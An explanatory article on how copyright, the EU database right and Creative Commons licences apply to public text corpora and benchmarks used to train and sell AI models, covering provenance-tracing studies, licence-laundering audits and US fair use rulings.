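# Licence terms of public language corpora and benchmarks, and what they allow in training and selling AI models

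## What a licence on a text corpus covers

A text corpus is a body of writing gathered into files for people or programs to study. Linguists have long built corpora, and developers now also use them to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict and produce text from very large numbers of examples. Some corpora also serve as benchmarks, meaning sets of tasks with known answers on which developers score a model. Thousands of corpora are free to download, often with a stated licence such as "CC BY-SA 4.0", "research use only" or "MIT", but sometimes with none. A licence is permission from a rights holder to do something that copyright or a similar right would otherwise forbid, on stated conditions. What it allows therefore depends on which rights the person granting it holds.

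### Copyright and the database right

Copyright does not require an application. In the United States, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, an author owns the copyright in a work from the moment of writing it down, provided the work has a minimal degree of creativity. A blog post easily meets this requirement. Only the owner may copy the work, distribute copies, perform or display it publicly, and make derivative works such as translations. For recent works, these rights last until seventy years after the author's death. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, names, titles or short phrases. It therefore protects the sentences of a news report but not the news itself, and a table of how often each word occurs in ten thousand reports is a set of facts.

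Labour alone does not earn copyright. A team that spends two years checking millions of sentence pairs for errors may add nothing original in the legal sense. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) protects this kind of investment with a separate database right, often called *sui generis* ("of its own kind"). Article 1 defines a database as a collection of independent works or data, arranged systematically, whose items a user can reach one by one. This covers most corpora. Article 3 gives copyright in the selection or arrangement if that is the author's own intellectual creation, but this copyright does not extend to the contents. Article 7 gives the database right to a maker who has made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker can stop others from extracting or re-using all of the contents, or a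 substantial part of them. Even a temporary transfer to another medium counts as extraction, so downloading the whole database does too. A lawful user may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, though taking small parts repeatedly and systematically can also infringe. There is no fixed threshold for "substantial", and courts look at both quantity and quality.

The database right lasts fifteen years from the first of January after the corpus is completed, or after it is first published if the maker publishes it within the original term. A corpus finished in 2010 and published in 2012 is therefore protected until the end of 2027. A substantial new investment in the corpus can start a new term.

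Article 11 of the EU Database Directive limits the database right to nationals, residents and firms of the EU. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving. According to the UK government's *Sui generis database rights* (2020), British databases made since 1 January 2021 are protected in the UK but not in the European Economic Area, while earlier rights continue in both. Outside Europe, only a few countries, such as South Korea and Mexico, have a similar right. A corpus that a US university compiles on its own therefore has no database right in Europe, though the same corpus might if a Finnish team had compiled it.

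### A licence matters only where someone needs permission

Both rights reserve particular acts to their owner, and a licence gives others permission to do them. If an act needs no permission, the licence's conditions do not apply to it. The Creative Commons licences, the best-known standard licences for text, include this rule explicitly. Clause 2(a)(2) of the non-commercial licence CC BY-NC 4.0, reproduced in the SPDX catalogue of licence texts as *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International*, states that where exceptions apply "this Public License does not apply". A copyright exception is a legal rule that allows a use without permission, such as fair use in the United States or the EU's rules on text and data mining. How far these exceptions cover AI training is disputed.

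People who choose strict licence terms to keep AI companies away may not succeed. *CC License Guidance*, issued by Creative Commons in September 2026, warns that a more restrictive licence may limit reuse by people without preventing use by AI, since many AI uses may fall outside copyright's scope.

Creative Commons' *Content mining* cautions that a website's terms of use can contractually bind a visitor who accepted them, even if copyright would have allowed the copying. Some database licences also work partly as contracts. According to Creative Commons, the Open Database License may create contractual duties in countries that have no database right. Creative Commons drafted its own licences to avoid that effect.

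### Three layers, often with three owners

Most corpora have three layers. The source text is the original writing. The annotation is what the corpus makers added, such as labels, questions and answers, or links between sentences and their translations. The packaging is the compiled set of files, including their selection and order, and usually some code.

NewsQA, a reading-comprehension test for machines, shows all three. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about more than 10,000 CNN articles and marked where the answers appear. CNN owns the articles. According to the notice on Microsoft's *NewsQA Dataset*, CNN gave permission for their use but does not waive any ownership rights in them. Microsoft's download contains only the questions and answers. The packaging is a set of scripts from Maluuba, a Canadian AI company that Microsoft bought. Users download the articles from another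 site and the questions from Microsoft, then run the scripts to join the two, because Maluuba cannot distribute the articles "for legal and technical reasons".

Copyright may cover some of the annotation but not all of it. Each answer is a pair of numbers. For one article, the answer to "who was acquitted" is 195 and 218, the character positions where a name begins and ends. These positions are facts about the article, so copyright probably doesn't protect them. A longer question is more likely to be protected, but a four-word one like "how many people died" probably isn't. Any copyright in the questions belonged first to the crowdworkers who wrote them, and whether it passed to the company depends on the terms they worked under.

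Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NewsQA*, the description page on the site where most developers look for data, lists the licence as "mit", a very permissive software licence. But the licence text further down the card is headed "NewsQA Code" and grants rights in "this software and associated documentation files", which fits the scripts and not the CNN stories. A developer who reads only the label will conclude that the more than 12,000 stories are free for any use, including commercial use.

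CNN's articles also appear in Stanford NLP's *CoQA*, a set of conversations about short passages. Its news passages come from the same DeepMind collection that NewsQA's users have to visit, and CoQA lists them under Apache, another software licence. Only CNN, or someone with CNN's authority, could put the articles under either licence, and the NewsQA notice suggests that this has not happened. CoQA's other passages are licensed according to their source: CC BY-SA 4.0 for literature and Wikipedia, a Microsoft research licence for the children's stories, and a separate licence for the school exam texts. The source texts in this one dataset therefore come under four sets of terms.

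The general rule behind these cases is that nobody can license rights they do not hold. CC BY-NC 4.0 grants only rights "that the Licensor has authority to license". An annotator who puts a Creative Commons licence on a file of other people's articles has therefore licensed the annotations at most. The licensor also gives no warranty of title or non-infringement, so a user who relied on the licence has no promise that it covered the articles.

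### The Creative Commons licences

Creative Commons, a US non-profit, builds its six licences from four elements. BY requires credit to the creator and is part of all six. SA, share-alike, requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence or a compatible one. NC, non-commercial, permits only uses not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment, a definition that can be hard to apply. ND, no-derivatives, forbids sharing adaptations. An adaptation, or "adapted material", is a work derived from the licensed one in a way that needs copyright permission. It is an open question whether a trained model counts as an adaptation.

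For someone who needs permission to mine a text, *Content mining* sorts the six 4.0 licences as follows:

| Licence | Mine for commercial purposes | Share the original | Share adapted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BY | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BY-SA | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the same or a compatible licence |
| BY-NC | No | Non-commercially | Non-commercially |
| BY-NC-SA | No | Non-commercially | Non-commercially, under the same or a compatible licence |
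| BY-ND | Yes | Yes | No |
| BY-NC-ND | No | Non-commercially | No |

The licence elements also differ in when they apply. In its primer on AI training, Creative Commons explains that BY, SA and ND apply only when the work or an adaptation is shared publicly, while NC applies to every use that needs permission, including a copy that never leaves the company's servers. A firm that privately trains a model for a commercial product, and shares nothing, has not yet triggered share-alike if the text is BY-SA, but is already in breach if the text is BY-NC, unless an exception covers the copying.

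Unlike the six Creative Commons licences, CC0 is a tool with which a rights holder gives up copyright and related rights, including database rights, as far as the law permits. Some legal systems may not allow a complete waiver. If the waiver fails, CC0 operates as an unconditional, irrevocable licence for any purpose, according to Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ*.

The version of a Creative Commons licence matters because versions treat the database right differently. Creative Commons' *CC's Next Generation Licenses* (2013) announced version 4.0, the first to license database rights on the same footing as copyright. Version 3.0 had deliberately neutralised them. Its European editions covered the right but waived every condition where it was the only right that applied. The general international edition did not mention the right, so a user did not have to follow the conditions but might need separate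 permission from the database maker, unless a court found an implied one. According to Creative Commons' *Version 4*, the 3.0 policy reflected the organisation's dislike of database rights, and it led some governments and data communities to avoid the licences or write their own.

Suppose a French institute compiles a large corpus of nineteenth-century newspaper articles that are out of copyright, and invests enough in it to gain a database right. Under a European edition of CC BY-NC 3.0, a company could extract the whole corpus and sell what it made from it, provided it copied nothing original by the institute. Under CC BY-NC 4.0, the non-commercial condition applies to the extraction, at least where the database right exists. The version matters less for a corpus of recent writing, because copyright in the sentences triggers the conditions under either one.

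Up to version 3.0, Creative Commons licences with the NoDerivatives (ND) condition did not allow users even to make adaptations. Version 4.0 lets users make them privately but not share them, a change intended partly to help text and data mining. Creative Commons still recommends against both NonCommercial (NC) and ND for databases meant for scholarly use, but corpus makers often choose NC anyway.

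### A public corpus without a licence

A missing licence leaves any copyright in a corpus intact, although many people take it to mean that there are no restrictions. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, in the *1971 revision of Berne*, the enjoyment and exercise of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality". An author therefore does not have to register, print a notice or state terms to keep those rights. Someone who downloads an unlicensed corpus has a copy of it but no permission from the rights holders.

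A corpus released without a licence can still be used in some ways. Copyright exceptions apply to it, and facts and text whose copyright has expired are free to use. In the United States, that text currently includes everything published there before 1931. Existing licences on the source text also continue to apply. Under the Creative Commons 4.0 licences, every recipient automatically receives an offer from the original licensor, so a CC BY-SA 4.0 article copied into an unlicensed corpus is still available under CC BY-SA 4.0. The user lacks permission for anything the corpus makers added and hold rights in, and for any source text that had no licence.

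### From single datasets to collections

Developers often work with aggregates, which are collections of datasets that came with their own terms. OPUS, which Jörg Tiedemann of the University of Helsinki founded, is a large collection of parallel corpora (sentences paired with their translations) drawn from film subtitles, parliamentary records, software manuals and many other sources. BUCC, named after the workshops on Building and Using Comparable Corpora, tests how well a program finds the translated sentence pairs hidden in two collections of text in different languages. MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, scores programs that turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It draws on hundreds of existing datasets, including BUCC. A single MTEB run can therefore involve the rights of newspapers, Wikipedia editors, annotators and the people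 who compiled the datasets at each stage.

### Four acts

The grant in CC BY-NC 4.0 covers reproducing and sharing the material, and producing, reproducing and sharing adaptations of it. Training and testing do not appear in the grant, so a developer has to work out which legally recognised acts the plan involves. Four such acts come up often.

Training a model involves copying works at several stages. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) summarises a May 2025 report in which the Office examined the copies made in downloading works, converting them, moving the dataset to fast storage and showing the works to the model in batches. The Office concluded that these steps could establish a prima facie case of infringement, which leaves open whether fair use excuses them. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) focuses on what a model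 takes from the works, namely facts, ideas, general patterns and statistical relationships, none of which copyright protects. The two positions are compatible because the Office's conclusion concerns the copies made during training, not what the model extracts from them.

**Testing a model.** Evaluating a model also copies the data, though usually much less of it, and produces a score without changing the model. Some licensors treat evaluation as a separate permission. The *Montreal Data License (MDL)*, a template written for machine-learning data, has separate rights for benchmarking, for research that creates or improves models, and for publishing those models. The benchmarking right allows a company to measure its model's performance but not to carry over any resulting weights, code or modifications. Creative Commons licences do not make this distinction.

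**Redistributing the data.** Publicly releasing the files, or a cleaned version of them, is the act copyright owners most clearly control, and it triggers the BY, SA and ND conditions. NewsQA avoided this by leaving out the news stories.

**Releasing the model** means publishing its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, or selling access to a service that runs on them. It is hard to tell whether a released model contains any of the training text, because models sometimes memorise passages. According to Creative Commons' primer, the only way to find out at present is to look for outputs substantially similar to an original. A model that has memorised nothing may not be subject to copyright in its training data, but the copying done to train it still needed permission or an exception.

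### The order of questions

*Content mining* begins by asking whether the activity needs permission. In practice, a company that wants to fine-tune a commercial model on NewsQA, for example, first has to find out which terms apply to each layer of the corpus. Otherwise it can't tell whose permission it might need, or whether a contract applies as well.

1. Which terms apply? CNN's notice governs the articles and the MIT licence governs the scripts. The questions need their own search, since the "mit" label does not settle them.
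2. Does the planned act need permission? Training copies the articles in full, so it does, unless an exception such as fair use covers the copying. If one does, copyright licence conditions fall away for that act, and only contract terms could still bind.
3. If it does need permission, what do the terms allow? CNN's notice records a permission for NewsQA's makers and grants the public nothing, so the company would have to ask CNN. Had the passages been the Wikipedia ones in CoQA, CC BY-SA 4.0 would have allowed commercial training without asking.
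4. What must the company pass on? If it publishes the scripts, Microsoft's copyright notice and the MIT text go with them. If it publishes a cleaned-up set of those Wikipedia passages, it has to credit the source, link to the licence, indicate its changes and offer any adaptation under BY-SA or a compatible licence.

The answers can differ between the four acts, so a company that plans to train, test and release has to go through the list for each one.

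## Finding the terms that apply to a corpus

Developers rarely get a corpus from the people who made it. Someone downloads the original, converts the files, uploads a copy to a hosting site and fills in the licence field or leaves it blank. Someone else merges that copy into a larger collection and fills in the licence field again. To find the terms that apply, a developer has to trace the corpus back through every copy until they have found a rights holder's statement for each layer or confirmed that none exists.

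*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced 1,858 text datasets by hand in this way, and gives the rules they followed. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), from the same volunteer group, adds the terms of the websites and AI models that supplied the text.

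### From the dataset card back to the source

The search starts with checking who entered the licence label on the dataset card. Mahari and colleagues accepted a Hugging Face label only if the dataset's creators had uploaded it. Anyone else who fills in the field is guessing what the creators wanted. The rest of the card is often more useful than the label, because it may link to the original repository, the paper and any older datasets that went into this one.

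The next place to look is the makers' own repository, usually on GitHub. A LICENSE file in the top folder may cover only the code. Mahari and colleagues counted a licence only where the repository mentioned or linked it in reference to the data. By that rule, a line in the README that puts the annotations under CC BY 4.0 counts as a licence for the annotations, but an MIT file beside a folder of scripts, with no mention of the data, doesn't count as a licence for the text. A company's lawyers may still decide to rely on the MIT file, but they would be accepting a risk.

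Licence terms change, so it is worth saving a dated copy of any that are found. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, sampled 84 licence discussions on Hugging Face dataset pages. In 37 of them, people discussed a licence for a dataset that had none, and in 36 they discussed a change to an existing licence.

The paper describing a corpus often gives details that its repository leaves out, such as where the text came from and who annotated it. Mahari and colleagues had volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find the original sources of the datasets they studied, because the makers had not recorded the sources anywhere more convenient.

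Each website named in the paper then needs its own check, and a page can be subject to both a licence on the text and the site's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues give the example of YouTube, where a creator can put a video under a permissive licence but the site's terms still forbid crawling by outsiders. Reddit and Stack Overflow have also adopted restrictive terms. A developer who only downloads the finished corpus may never have accepted any of these terms, so they may not bind that developer as a contract. The developer can still use them to judge how the makers got the text and who might object.

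The last check is for text that an AI model wrote. Mahari and colleagues found that the makers of about 12% of the datasets they studied had used OpenAI's models for annotation. OpenAI's 2023 terms of use forbade customers to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. These terms are a contract and not a copyright licence, so they bind the customer who generated the text. OpenAI would find it harder to pursue a stranger who downloads the dataset, though Mahari and colleagues do not rule out other claims, such as unfair competition. They also leave open whether the customer breaks the contract by publishing the dataset, since publishing does not itself compete with OpenAI but may help others to do so.

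Any of these sources may itself be a corpus with a card, a repository and a paper, and then the search has to be repeated for that corpus. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, built at the Korean company LG, that repeats the search until it finds no further sources. For 2,086 popular datasets with at least one identifiable source, the longest chain of sources behind each dataset averaged 2.2 links, and the maximum was 16.

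Kim and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset with an MIT label on Hugging Face. Their agent found that UltraFeedback's makers had used GPT-4 and several older datasets, including UltraChat and ShareGPT, and traced the sources further back to Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages. UltraFeedback was rated safe for commercial use on its own label, but fell to the riskiest class once Kim and colleagues counted its sources, because of Common Crawl and GPT-4.

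LG publishes these traces in a free database called NEXUS, which can save a developer much of the work of tracing. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* lists the six types into which the agent sorts sources: datasets, content providers, platforms, AI models, software tools and "underspecified". The last is for descriptions such as "a collection of books gathered from websites", which the agent treats as copyrighted works that someone crawled. That is a sensible default when tracing by hand, too. Lawyers check the results, but LG does not guarantee them.

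A developer who finds no terms for a corpus can only ask its makers. They may not reply, which leaves the corpus unlicensed. Wang and colleagues found that GitHub maintainers closed 61% of licence issues within a day. On Hugging Face, 40% of the licence discussions on dataset pages and half of those on model pages were still open when the team collected them.

### How far to trust a label

Tracing licences takes time, but it finds many that hosting sites leave out. Mahari and colleagues found that GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that matched research papers with their code and data, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets they studied. After the team traced the licences, 31% of the datasets still had none specified.

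The best-known figure from the study is that 66% of the Hugging Face labels fell into a different use category from the one the team found. That needs unpacking, because it counts blanks as labels, and blanks make up about three-quarters of the mismatches. More telling are the 462 datasets whose Hugging Face label allowed commercial use:

| What the team found for the 462 datasets | Number | Share |
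|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 38% |
| No licence for the data | 164 | 35% |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 26% |

If a company had filtered Hugging Face for commercially usable data in 2023, most of the datasets it found would have had the wrong licence label. Mahari and colleagues attribute the over-permissive labels to contributors who mistook a licence on GitHub code for a licence on the data. Their own categories are also disputable, because they treated OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, which is stricter than the wording of those terms.

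Missing labels can also make datasets seem more restricted than they are. Of the 1,289 datasets for which Hugging Face showed no licence, 677 turned out to allow commercial use, so a developer who skips every unlabelled dataset misses a lot of usable data.

Longpre and colleagues then asked whether a correct licence on a dataset is consistent with the terms of its sources. They looked at 3,717 text datasets, along with some speech and video. About a quarter of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence. But measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models process, 99.8% of the text came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. For 79% of tokens, the dataset had such a restriction on a source, but its own licence was permissive or missing.

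The 99.8% figure looks worse than it is, because one restricted source is enough to mark a whole dataset as restricted, however little text came from it. Also, the usual restriction on text was a model provider's ban on building competing models, which is narrower than a ban on commercial use. A bank that fine-tunes a small model to sort its customers' letters is arguably not competing with OpenAI. The 79% figure is more useful because it estimates how much text comes from sources with restrictions that the dataset's licence does not mention. Longpre and colleagues also found that most collections do not list the terms of the datasets they contain, so a developer can't easily pick out the ones that are fine to use.

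Kim and colleagues ran their agent on 3,612 datasets, including the 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and on everything used to make them, for a total of 17,429 datasets, websites, models and tools. The agent could find terms for only 8,072 of these. Of the 2,852 datasets whose own licence allowed commercial use, 605 (21%) still allowed it once the agent took their sources' terms into account. The researchers also counted 9,905 cases of improper redistribution among 25,266 links between a dataset and a direct source. In 8,268 cases, the source's terms did not permit redistribution at all. In the other 1,637, the new dataset did not meet a condition such as share-alike.

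How much weight the 21% can bear depends on the scoring. The agent marks each source from 1 (riskiest) to 5 (safest) on 14 criteria, such as whether a licence exists and whether it allows modification. The score of a dataset is then

Score = Σ_c w_c · min_d R_c(d)

where R_c(d) is the mark of source d on criterion c, w_c is the weight of that criterion, and the minimum runs over the dataset and everything behind it. In other words, the worst mark on each criterion counts, wherever in the chain it comes from. One crawled website among twenty clean sources can sink a dataset. The scoring also treats unlicensed web text as a high risk, which amounts to assuming that training on it needs permission. A developer who is confident that an exception applies would end up with more than 605 usable datasets.

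The tracing itself seems good. On 216 test datasets, Kim and colleagues compared the agent's list of sources with a list that five legal experts had agreed on. Their score was the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either. The agent scored 81%, and lawyers who did the task alone scored 64%. The agent took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207. LG was testing its own product, but the gap is large, and the lawyers' score suggests that tracing a big collection by hand would be unreliable.

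### Licence laundering

A developer who starts from a finished model has to look at least one step behind the model's own licence label to find the terms on its training data. Licence laundering happens when a dataset's terms are lost or replaced, or a licence appears that nobody granted, as the data passes into models and applications. Books3 is an example of both. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, though the rights holders had granted no licence. Companies then trained models on it and released them under their own terms, without the MIT label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the largest count so far of such chains from dataset to model to application. It was the last of three audits by the same group at Queen's University in Canada.

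For the first, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, everything they could get from Hugging Face up to April 2025. They then searched GitHub for Python code that loads any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, and found 136,375 projects. To judge each link, they used a compatibility matrix, a table of which licences may follow which. They also ran the same links through two existing matrices, one from an EU licensing tool and one from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues. The percentages are the share of links that each matrix counted as violations:

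| Link | Jewitt and colleagues' matrix | EU matrix | Jiang and colleagues' matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to GitHub project | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to GitHub project | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The middle row shows how much the result depends on the rules used. The older matrices were made for ordinary software licences. The new one adds rules for licences written for AI models, such as Meta's Llama licence, which forbid certain uses and require users to pass the terms on. Projects with a permissive licence that load such a model account for 84.9% of the violations in that row, but many of these may not be violations. A project can load a model by name from Hugging Face without containing any of its weights, so an MIT label on the project's own code can be accurate.

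The dataset-to-model row is more reliable, since the EU matrix gives a similar figure. The most common violation there, at 37.4% of the total, was a model with a permissive label trained on share-alike data. Only 3.9% of links from share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence. For non-commercial datasets the figure was 20.7%.

Wang and colleagues counted licence conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains that ran from GitHub projects to models and, in many cases, on to datasets. They found no declared licence for 35.4% of the projects, models and datasets involved. Their test was strict enough to flag an MIT-licensed project that uses an Apache-2.0 model, a combination that few developers would worry about. They chose 60 conflicts that looked real and fixable and reported them to the developers. Eleven developers confirmed the problem, nine denied it and forty had not answered. One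 confirmed case was a model for detecting malicious instructions in prompts, which was labelled Apache-2.0 although its training data included a dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0. Its developers have since fixed this. Since only about half of the developers who replied agreed, the 52% is probably well above the share of chains with a genuine breach.

For their second audit, the Queen's group looked at files instead of labels. The permissive licences MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow almost any reuse, as long as those who redistribute the work pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, built 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and kept the 28,724 in which all three had one of these labels. They then searched each repository for the licence text and for a notice that named a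 copyright holder:

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large companies did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 leading organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both. Even when the dataset or model had everything, only 16 of 58 models kept the dataset's notice, and only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links kept the model's notice.

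Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and argue that reuse without the text and notice may fall outside the licence, which would leave ordinary copyright in force. That seems too strong where the makers chose the label themselves, because their choice shows that they meant to allow reuse, and anyone can look up the MIT text. On the NewsQA card, the licence text under the heading "NewsQA Code" showed what the "mit" label covered. In practice, a developer who has only a label lacks that information, and without a notice may have no name to credit.

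Only the third audit, from July 2026, measures laundering directly. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. They sorted the licences into categories such as permissive, share-alike and non-commercial. In 62.3% of the chains, the dataset, model or application had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases.

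A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a licence appears at the model stage. The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, reaches 2,139 applications this way, and BookCorpus, a collection of books, reaches 1,695. The 62.3% is therefore a share of chains, not datasets, since a popular dataset is counted once for every path that leads from it. By carefully tracing a few dozen foundational datasets, a developer could answer the licensing question for a great many models.

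In the remaining 87,639 chains, all three had a declared licence, but 37.5% lost at least one licence category on the way. Share-alike terms applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains and to the application in only 739 (4.7%). Every category that imposes real obligations carried through less than 7% of the time, whereas permissive licences carried through 95.1%. These figures reflect habit more than care, because most developers put a permissive licence on their code whatever they build on. A permissive dataset and a permissive application will therefore usually match by default.

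All three Queen's audits can follow data into a model only if the model's makers list it, and in the February 2026 count by Jewitt and colleagues, makers had done so for only 136,890 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models (7.1%). Makers who list their data may be more careful than the rest, or they may just be more open about the same habits, and nobody knows which. The audits also accept labels as given. Jewitt and colleagues group the label "other" with no licence at all, though some datasets with that label may have valid custom terms. A label that changes along the chain is evidence of poor record-keeping. It is evidence of a breach only if the use needed permission and the licence condition extended to the model, and both points are disputed.

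### One model, 21 datasets

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is small and free, and it turns a sentence into a list of numbers. MTEB scores models of this kind. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,656 GitHub applications that use it. Its label on Hugging Face is Apache-2.0, a licence that allows commercial use.

The Apache label on *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* passes the first check because the model's publisher, Sentence Transformers, can license its own weights. Jewitt and colleagues found in their February audit that the repository does not include the full Apache text, but that is a minor gap. The label cannot license the training data, which Sentence Transformers lists more openly than most model makers do. The model's Hugging Face card names 21 datasets, including Stack Exchange posts, Yahoo Answers questions, scientific papers, WikiHow articles and image captions.

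Eight of the 21 names begin with "embedding-data/", a Hugging Face account. These are repackaged copies, so finding their terms means looking past their cards to the original sources. The one called QQP, for example, comes from Quora, whose users wrote the questions. According to Jewitt and colleagues, nine of the 21 datasets have no declared licence and three are share-alike. The other nine have some other label, which also needs checking. One user asked on Hugging Face how the Apache-2.0 licence could be right when the training data included MS MARCO and GooAQ, which the user understood to be closed to commercial use.

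The model's makers copied all 21 datasets, and for the nine unlicensed ones they could rely only on a copyright exception. A company that builds a search tool on the finished model has copied none of the data and has the makers' permission to use the weights. Its remaining risk is that a court might treat the weights as a copy or adaptation of the training text. A company that wants to retrain the model on the same data would have to copy the datasets, as the makers did. The Apache label doesn't help it, and it has to trace all 21 datasets itself.

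## Whether training needs permission at all

A developer may be free to train a commercial model on a corpus under a CC BY-NC licence, because the licence's conditions, including the non-commercial one, do not apply where a copyright exception covers the developer's copying. Whether an exception covers it depends on the country, who is training the model and, in the United States, what the finished model does.

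### What the licences provide

Under clause 2(a)(2) of the Creative Commons 4.0 licences, the licence terms don't apply to a use covered by fair use, fair dealing or another copyright exception. Clause 8(a) adds that nobody may interpret the licence as restricting a use that would be lawful without it. A licensor therefore can't argue that a company gave up fair use by downloading a BY-NC file.

Creative Commons turned this into a two-step test in a guide announced in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (May 2025). Step 1 is to check whether copyright applies to what the developer does, both in the copies made while collecting and preparing the data and in any passages the model has memorised. If an exception covers the copying and the model has memorised nothing, the analysis stops there, even if the dataset has a NonCommercial (NC) licence. Step 2 is to check whether the developer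 has triggered a particular licence condition, which for NC can happen without any sharing.

The announcement said that copyright often permits AI training. In April 2026, Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* was more cautious, saying that the licence conditions do not apply to training in many cases but might in others. The organisation had considered rewriting the licences to deal with AI but decided against it, because it designed them not to control anything beyond copyright. Its trademark policy also stops people from adding restrictions and still calling the result a Creative Commons licence. A developer should therefore treat the terms of a corpus labelled "CC BY 4.0, no AI training" as custom terms.

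Creative Commons also describes a cautious approach, which is to follow the licence conditions whether or not the law requires it. For NC text, this means seeking no commercial gain at any stage, from copying the data to sharing the model. Creative Commons admits that this likely goes further than the law requires. The approach suits a company that can easily do without the text.

### The United States: fair use

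Fair use is a defence to a claim of infringement, so the developer has to prove it. Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the user copied;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth fair use factors usually decide the case. The first factor favours a use that is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose and does not just replace the original.

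Three cases dominate the argument over whether training AI needs permission. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the owner of the legal database Westlaw sued a start-up that built a search tool for lawyers. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, so Ross bought training material from a contractor, LegalEase, that had drawn on Westlaw's headnotes. These are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors attach to court opinions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, book authors sued the makers of the Claude and Llama language models.

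In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it, the ABA Journal reported. Ross's tool helped people find relevant law, as Westlaw does. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* stresses that the tool was non-generative and returned existing opinions without writing anything new. Four months later, two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup in *Bartz* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey*, found the training of generative models highly transformative. A generative model thus has a stronger argument on the first fair use factor than a search tool, although it seems more likely to compete with writers.

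The judges disagreed most about market harm. Bibas counted harm to Westlaw and to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup thought that competition from text written by Claude was no different in kind from competition by schoolchildren who had learned to write from the authors' books. Chhabria rejected that comparison because one person with a model can quickly produce enormous numbers of competing books. He thought that this flooding of the market, which he called dilution, would often defeat fair use. But as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains, he held that the authors had to win decisively on market harm because Meta's use was so transformative, and they had offered no evidence of such harm. Meta therefore won against those thirteen authors, but the opinion showed how other authors could win against it.

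Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences. The objection to counting them is that the reasoning is circular, since every unpaid use deprives the owner of a fee the owner might have charged, and the fourth factor would always favour the owner. The argument for counting them is that publishers now sell such licences, so the loss isn't hypothetical. Someone who gives text away under CC BY has little income to lose, but a corpus maker who offers BY-NC for free and sells a commercial licence can use its prices as evidence of lost income.

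The judges also disagreed about pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, including Books3, and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup assessed the library separately from the training, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes, and held that fair use covered the training and the scanning of print books Anthropic had bought, but not the pirated library. He also noted that the library copies lacked internal controls on access, unlike the secured copies in Google's book-scanning project, which an earlier court had found to be fair use. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as a step towards training and excused them, but he left open a claim that Meta had shared parts of the books with others while downloading them over a file-sharing network.

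Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That seems wrong, because Anthropic paid to settle claims about its pirated library after Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use, and a settlement sets no precedent. For users of public corpora, the risk is in where the files came from. Books3 carries this risk under any licence label, unlike blog posts that their authors put online under BY-NC.

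### The American appeals

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that it was the first US appeal court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, but that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". Their decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Judges elsewhere may follow it but need not.

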